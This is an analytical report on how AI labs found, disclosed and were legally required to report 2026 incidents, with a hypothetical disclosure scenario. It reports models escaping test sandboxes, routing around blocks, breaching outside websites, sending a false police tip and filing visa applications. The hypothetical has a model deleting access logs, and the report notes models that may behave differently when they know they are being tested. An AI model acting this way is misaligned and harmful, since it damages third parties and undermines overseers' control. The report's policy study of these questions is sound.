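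Philadelphia's police said that on 18 July Claude had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked the model to invent tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The website that received the tip marked it as spam and never forwarded it, so the police did not learn of it until Anthropic told them on 7 October.

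The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the police criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip. The delay was actually more than eleven weeks. Anthropic told the government that it had discovered these cases in late September, so most of the delay came before it found the incident. It then took at least a week to notify the police, compared with three days to notify the organizations affected by the July incidents.

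These cases suggest that Anthropic first drew a rather narrow lesson from the summer. The practices it published in August restricted internet access in cybersecurity tests, but a model can also cause trouble by filling in forms on random websites. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations in general only after the October findings. Claude sent the Philadelphia tip three days before OpenAI's disclosure, so no lesson from that disclosure could have prevented it. The 19 visa applications in August are more troubling, because by then Anthropic knew that its models had reached real systems during tests.

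It is also unclear why the September search did not reveal these cases. Anthropic was looking for incidents about as serious as the first four, so it may have seen the forms and judged them minor. The relevant records may also have been outside the 481 million, or the scan may have missed them.

The full sequence shows how often a company needed someone else to prompt it:

| Incident | When it happened | How it came to light | When the public learned |
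|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models and Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face detected it; OpenAI's own alert followed | 16 and 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three | From April | Anthropic searched after OpenAI's disclosure | 30 July |
| UK institute's test of Mythos 5 | Before August | The institute reported it | 4 August |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | Anthropic was preparing records for METR | 9 September |
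| Forms and other actions by Claude | May to August, for the known dates | Anthropic found them in late September | 9 October |

### How much did the companies learn?

The best evidence of vicarious learning is still Anthropic's decision to search in July. There is no comparison group, but Anthropic had overlooked the evidence for months and found it almost as soon as a competitor described a similar problem. The timing is hard to explain any other way. Anthropic also described the steps itself, whereas Madsen and Desai had to infer learning about rockets from decades of launch records.

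It is harder to tell whether this made the models safer. In Anthropic's simulation of part of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement, but 30 percent is still high. Anthropic had also been trying to reduce such behavior since before the summer, so the disclosures cannot explain all of the improvement. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the UK institute likewise found that newer Claude models attacked less. However, the newer models' output also stated more often that they were being tested, and their behavior might differ when there is no sign of a test.

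Counting new incidents would be a more direct measure, but serious ones are so rare that it would take a long time. Anthropic's first search found three separate incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in about 47,000. At that rate, the next 20,000 runs would have a 65 percent chance of containing no incident (e^(−20,000/47,000)). Anthropic would need about 141,000 runs without an incident to be 95 percent confident that the rate had fallen. The count also depends on how thoroughly a company searches, as the fourth incident showed.

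The public sees only a small part of what the companies find. On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many of them still secret. Her sources counted unsuccessful attempts and tests that tempt models to misbehave, and said that most cases had caused no known harm, so many would count as near misses. The companies run so many tests that even a low rate produces large numbers. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5 percent of runs in one test designed to tempt it, which would amount to 15,000 attempts in a million runs.

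A lab can have good reason to keep most of its incident reports private. NASA turns only a small fraction of its reports into alerts, and nobody would benefit from reading tens of thousands of accounts of failed escapes. But NASA's analysts have no stake in which reports become alerts, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic choose which of their own failures to disclose.

In late July, OpenAI said its review had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion, and two months later its chief executive, Sam Altman, still called that intrusion the worst case. But in September, OpenAI and outside researchers disclosed a series of other incidents. OpenAI's agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website. Mills reports that OpenAI then paused training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards, and that Altman admitted the review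 had been slower than he wanted. These incidents were less severe than the Hugging Face intrusion, but knowing about them in July would have been useful to other developers, because they involved targets outside the technology industry and Anthropic did not find its own problems with government websites until late September.

Those findings came soon after OpenAI's September disclosures, so Anthropic may have learned from its competitor a second time. There is much less evidence for this than in July, when Anthropic said explicitly what had prompted its search.

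Almost everything known about how labs learned from each other's disclosures concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. In July Anthropic encouraged other labs to review their own tests, but it could not make them do so or publish the results. The two companies' reports do not show whether Google, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers took the advice. Outsiders should therefore be careful about treating OpenAI and Anthropic as the least safe developers because they have disclosed the most. As in Denrell's example of hidden failures, a company that never searched its records could look just as safe as one that searched thoroughly and found nothing.

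## Rules and choices for disclosing frontier-model incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic published most of their 2026 incident reports by choice. Laws in California and the EU require developers to report some incidents, and laws in New York and Illinois will soon do the same. But these laws mainly cover events that have already caused serious harm, and the reports go to governments, not to the competitors who could check for the same flaw.

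### California's SB 53

California's law on frontier AI, usually called SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

- someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
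- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model evading control, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction.

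The fourth event most closely matches OpenAI's July incident, in which agents used an unapproved channel and found new routes to the internet after staff blocked the old ones. But a lawyer could argue that the agents got past an obstacle without deceiving anyone, or that the incident did not make harm on the scale of 50 deaths more likely. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no breakout so far has clearly met the definition.

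A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report must give the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

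The 24-hour rule applies only to incidents that already meet the definition. If a model disabled a hospital's equipment but nobody had yet been harmed, the company might not have to report it under either deadline unless the model had also deceived its developer, even though a warning would be most useful at that point.

Both deadlines also start when a company discovers an incident, so a company that never searches its records never has to report. When Claude sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, most of the delay came before Anthropic found out.

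The public cannot get the reports through a records request. The legislature exempted them because they might contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". The state may share them with other government bodies, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security. The public will instead get an annual report of anonymized, aggregated information, first due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The first annual report may contain almost nothing if companies decided that none of the 2026 incidents qualified.

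### The allegation against OpenAI

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. On 14 September 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking this rule at least three times.

In the framework it published in May, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to assign a risk tier for each. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older framework, which, according to the Midas Project, doesn't cover loss of control, the risk that OpenAI's July incident had made prominent.

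The law allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only California's attorney general can seek. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. A competitor that reads about the case could publish its risk tiers or, because each company writes its own framework, promise less in its next one.

### Other American rules

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. They shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but define an incident in essentially the same way as California, according to Fischer and Presta. A company with no duty to report an incident in California will probably have none in New York either.

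No federal law specifically requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behavior by their models, but some general laws may apply. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states also require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. A pending federal bill would require reports of dangerous behavior, such as attempts to evade human oversight, even before it causes harm.

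The White House made a much broader demand on 9 October 2026, after learning of Anthropic's visa applications. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and called this "not optional". But Curi and colleagues point out that the statement did not specify a penalty or means of enforcement. It also did not define an incident or specify whom a company should tell. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, six days after the statement, but asked one of its leaders, Emil Michael, to build a reporting system.

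The next day, federal agencies defined a "control incident" in voluntary guidance, which *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) summarizes. In a control incident, an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. The incident counts even if nobody outside the company is affected, but not if an outsider tricked the agent into it. The guidance also covers near misses, and the agencies ask companies to keep tamper-resistant logs and find the root cause. The visa applications would probably qualify as a control incident, although they are far from meeting California's definition.

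This guidance could eventually become enforceable under California law. SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with federal guidance that is at least as strict as its own reporting rules. If the state decides that this guidance qualifies, a developer that chose this option and then ignored the guidance would be breaking state law.

### Serious incidents in the European Union

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". The AI Office gained the power to enforce this duty on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk systems, such as software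 that screens job applicants. After a July 2026 amendment, most high-risk obligations start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules start on 2 August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Under the Act, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). This definition is broader than California's, but it is unclear whether it includes a break-in that copies some data. The Commission has said in non-binding guidance that cybersecurity breaches count. Fischer and Presta doubt that the law covered OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident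 Reporting* that the law did cover it, but may not cover future incidents.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office anyway. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company did not file a formal report about another incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information because it considered their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

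*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists the specific deadlines that a voluntary code of practice substitutes for "without undue delay." A developer that follows the code has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for the other harms. It then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The developer can report the root cause and any related near misses after the first report, which is sensible because engineers rarely know the cause in the first week.

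Article 78 of the Act, in force since August 2025, requires officials to protect the trade secrets, source code and security-sensitive information they receive. It applies to incident reports, so competitors cannot expect to read them, though a developer can still publish its own account.

The possible penalties are much larger than California's. Latham & Watkins puts the maximum fine for failing to report at 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, so a company with 40 billion euros in revenue could owe 1.2 billion.

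| Rule | What triggers it | Who must hear | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| California SB 53, imminent danger | Critical safety incident that could soon kill or seriously injure | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Essentially California's definition | State authorities | 72 hours |
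| EU AI Act | Serious incident | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code |
| White House demand | Any incident involving a company's models | Not specified | Immediately |
| US securities rules | Cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | Investors | Four business days after that decision |
| US state breach laws | Exposure of certain personal data | The people affected, sometimes regulators | Varies |

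### When a report becomes evidence

A good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same information. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to publish as little as possible.

The risk of criminal charges seems fairly low. Fischer and Presta note that the main US computer crime law requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to show when a model acted by itself. But Merken and Scarcella explain that prosecutors could argue that a company recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct. A report that mentions ignored warnings would help prosecutors make that argument. In a lawsuit, a victim might only have to show that the company was careless.

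Under the EU's reporting template, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this doesn't stop anyone from using the facts in the report. American aviation law goes further by making the NTSB's conclusions about an accident inadmissible in a lawsuit for damages. A similar rule for AI could keep a company's analysis of its own mistakes out of court while letting victims use the underlying logs. The main difficulty is that victims may not know which logs to ask for without reading the analysis.

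On 12 November 2026 the White House task force discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report AI-powered attacks without fearing legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. It adopted no new protection. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's website, claims that officials urged agencies to limit liability for AI companies for 12 months. If that is right, it matters what the companies must do in return, because protection for any report, however incomplete, would have covered Cruise even though it left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

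### Details that could help attackers

OpenAI and Anthropic faced an unusually hard disclosure decision in late 2026, when they found weaknesses in cryptography and told the US government. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favors careful disclosure but warns that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

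Someone who finds an ordinary software flaw can tell the maker privately and publish the details after an agreed period, often 90 days. This works because the maker can usually fix the flaw by then. But replacing a widely used encryption method could take years, so publishing a weakness in one on a fixed deadline might expose people who had no way to protect themselves. Keeping the weakness secret is also risky, since organizations that don't know about it have less reason to start replacing the method.

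Most lessons from the 2026 incidents are much easier to share. An attacker gains nothing from reading that labs should check that a test environment is offline. The dangerous part of an incident report is usually the description of a flaw in someone else's system, which a developer can leave out without hiding its own mistake. Sharing is harder when the lesson is the model's method of attack. The developer could then describe the kind of method publicly and share the steps privately with those who have to defend against it.

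### METR's right to publish

A company that decides what is too dangerous to publish can use that power to hide embarrassing information, so it helps if somebody independent has seen the full evidence. METR, the evaluator that investigated both companies' incidents, has the right to publish its findings on Anthropic. Anthropic can redact sensitive material but cannot veto publication.

METR's November 2026 report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, shows how much that exception can matter. The report was about the speed of Anthropic's research, not an incident. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative because that evidence could help other developers speed up too.

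SB 53 allows developers to redact the documents it makes them publish in order to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Anthropic's reason could plausibly fall under either trade secrets or public safety. The two deserve different treatment, because protecting a trade secret mainly benefits the company.

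METR at least tells its readers that important evidence is missing, which a company might not do. METR also said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so METR's right to publish seems real. But engineers at other labs cannot learn from evidence that only METR has seen. When reporting on an incident, METR could give the reason for each redaction and say whether the missing passage would change what other labs should do.

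### Sharing among competitors

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that harm competition. If OpenAI tells Anthropic that its models escaped through a particular kind of software, that is unlikely to be a problem. Discussing prices or release dates would be riskier, as would agreeing that neither company will launch a model until both have fixed the flaw. Such an agreement might make the public safer, but it would delay new products.

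The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room to work together on safety than the debate over a special antitrust waiver suggests. US antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to cause concern. A 2015 law gave companies explicit protection when they exchange information about cyber threats and defenses, but EconoTimes reports that that protection is due to lapse on 11 December 2026. Even if Congress renews the law, it may not cover the most useful lessons. An account of how a model broke through a security control might count as threat information, but an explanation of how the model's training made it too persistent probably would not.

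Publishing largely avoids the issue, because a company that publishes on its own makes no agreement with a competitor. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search in July without any private exchange. If details are too sensitive to publish, developers could send them to an outside body, which would pass on the technical lesson and leave out commercial information.

### Databases built from news reports

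Several public databases collect AI failures. The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit and edit reports, most of them news articles, while the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to find incidents in the news.

These databases are good for showing that a kind of failure has happened before. A retailer planning to install face-matching cameras could search for false accusations and find several cases within minutes, including Rite Aid's. It could also see which groups of people were harmed and what kinds of system were involved, and then test for those problems.

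Incident databases are much worse at showing how common a failure is, because they contain neither the number of users nor the share of failures that journalists missed. Suppose a famous chatbot with 100 million users has ten incidents in a database, and an obscure one with one million users has one. The obscure chatbot has ten times as many recorded incidents per user. If journalists noticed half of the famous chatbot's failures and only 5 percent of the obscure one's, each actually had about 20, and the obscure one had 100 times as many failures per user.

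News reports also seldom establish the technical cause, and they can preserve a mistaken explanation. An entry based only on coverage from July 2026 would still contain the explanation that Claude mistook real systems for part of a simulation, although Anthropic said in September that it was no longer confident in this. Near misses inside a company rarely reach the news. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an outside lab's test, but Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public nearly two months later, and only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. The databases might not have recorded the incident if the newspaper had not asked.

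Editors could improve an entry by linking to the company's own report, noting corrections, and stating whether anyone has confirmed the cause. Even with these improvements, the collection could not be used to measure which company is safest.

### One incident and the people who need to know

The rest of this section applies the evidence from other industries and from the summer of 2026 to an invented incident. No study has tested these deadlines on AI developers.

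Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a frontier developer finds that an unreleased model escaped from a coding test ten days earlier. The model used a previously unknown flaw in popular file-transfer software to enter a medical supplier's server. It copied the records of 2,000 patients and deleted part of the access log. As far as anyone knows, nobody has been physically harmed.

California, New York and Illinois would probably not require a report, since the model injured nobody and deceived the supplier, not its developer. The EU's code would give the developer until 6 March to report if the break-in counts as a serious cybersecurity breach. The White House would expect to hear immediately. State breach laws might require someone to notify the patients. These rules would not require anyone to inform other labs or outside evaluators.

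| Who | What they need | By when | What can wait or stay private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical supplier | Times, accounts used, records copied or deleted, and an engineer to call | 2 March | Why the model did it |
| Software maker | Exact description of the flaw | 2 March | The supplier's name |
| Regulator | The developer's name, known harm, sequence of events, and first repairs | 4 March | Full root cause |
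| Other labs | The kind of test and escape, and what to search for in their records | 4 March | The supplier's name and the exact flaw |
| Outside evaluators | Full logs, the same version of the model, and permission to rerun the test and publish | 15 March | Patients' details |
| Public | What happened, who is at risk and what they should do | 8 March | Technical report, until 30 May or an earlier repair |

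The developer should tell the supplier first, because only the supplier can check its other systems and warn the patients. The developer should phone someone, even if it knows very little. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached the government's Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its own investigation first.

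Other labs need a notice almost as quickly, but it can be short, since Anthropic needed little technical detail to start its search in July. The notice might tell labs to search their coding tests for unexpected outside connections. They would need a longer account later if the cause turned out to be in the model's training.

Outside evaluators can start later if the developer preserves everything on the first day. Anthropic's explanation of its models' behavior changed after its researchers reran one of the incidents, which they could not have done without the old model and records. The regulator's first reply could require the developer to preserve such material, well before the regulator decides whether anyone broke the law.

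The public deadline is the hardest to justify precisely. A week gives the supplier time to secure its server and contact patients. The 90-day period for the technical report follows the usual practice for software flaws and should end early if the maker releases a fix.

### Named, anonymized or delayed

The developer in this example could publish under its own name on 8 March, let an outside body publish an anonymous account, or wait until the end of May and publish everything.

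Named publication puts the most pressure on the developer. The EPA's watch list suggests that being named can by itself improve a company's conduct, and customers can ask whether the product they use is affected. The best argument against it is that developers usually find these incidents by searching their own records. If each discovery leads to headlines and lawsuits, the easiest way to avoid them is to search less. The company that searched most thoroughly would also look the most dangerous. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring every frontier developer to search its test records regularly, so that developers no longer benefit from not knowing about incidents.

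An anonymous account could reach other labs within days and give the developer less reason to hide the incident. But anonymity may not last, because reporters could call all of the few frontier developers, and the medical supplier could name the developer responsible. A State Department official told reporters about Anthropic's visa applications the day after the company reported them. If the name came out, anonymity would have given the developer little protection, and customers might have spent weeks wondering whose model it was. In the earlier calculation of learning gains, anonymized publication can lose its advantage over naming if readers can guess the firm and companies report less as a result. Anonymity suits near misses better, because they have no outside victim who might talk, and a neutral body could combine cases from several labs.

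Delay gives the software maker time to repair the flaw and the developer time to get its explanation right, but other labs keep running similar tests in the meantime. Anthropic's first search found one incident in about 47,000 runs. If the other labs together did 10,000 such runs a week at that rate, they could expect about 2.7 more incidents during a 90-day delay, compared with 0.09 in the three days before an early notice. The figure of 10,000 is invented, and a notice prevents incidents only if labs act on it. Still, the gap is large enough that delaying the warning seems hard to defend, even if withholding the exact flaw for that long seems defensible.

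A developer could therefore combine the options by issuing a brief notice that names the company in the first week, disclosing the exact flaw after repairing it, and reporting near misses anonymously. The early notice would still discourage some companies from looking for incidents. A legal duty to search would help only if a regulator or outside evaluator could check that the search was thorough.
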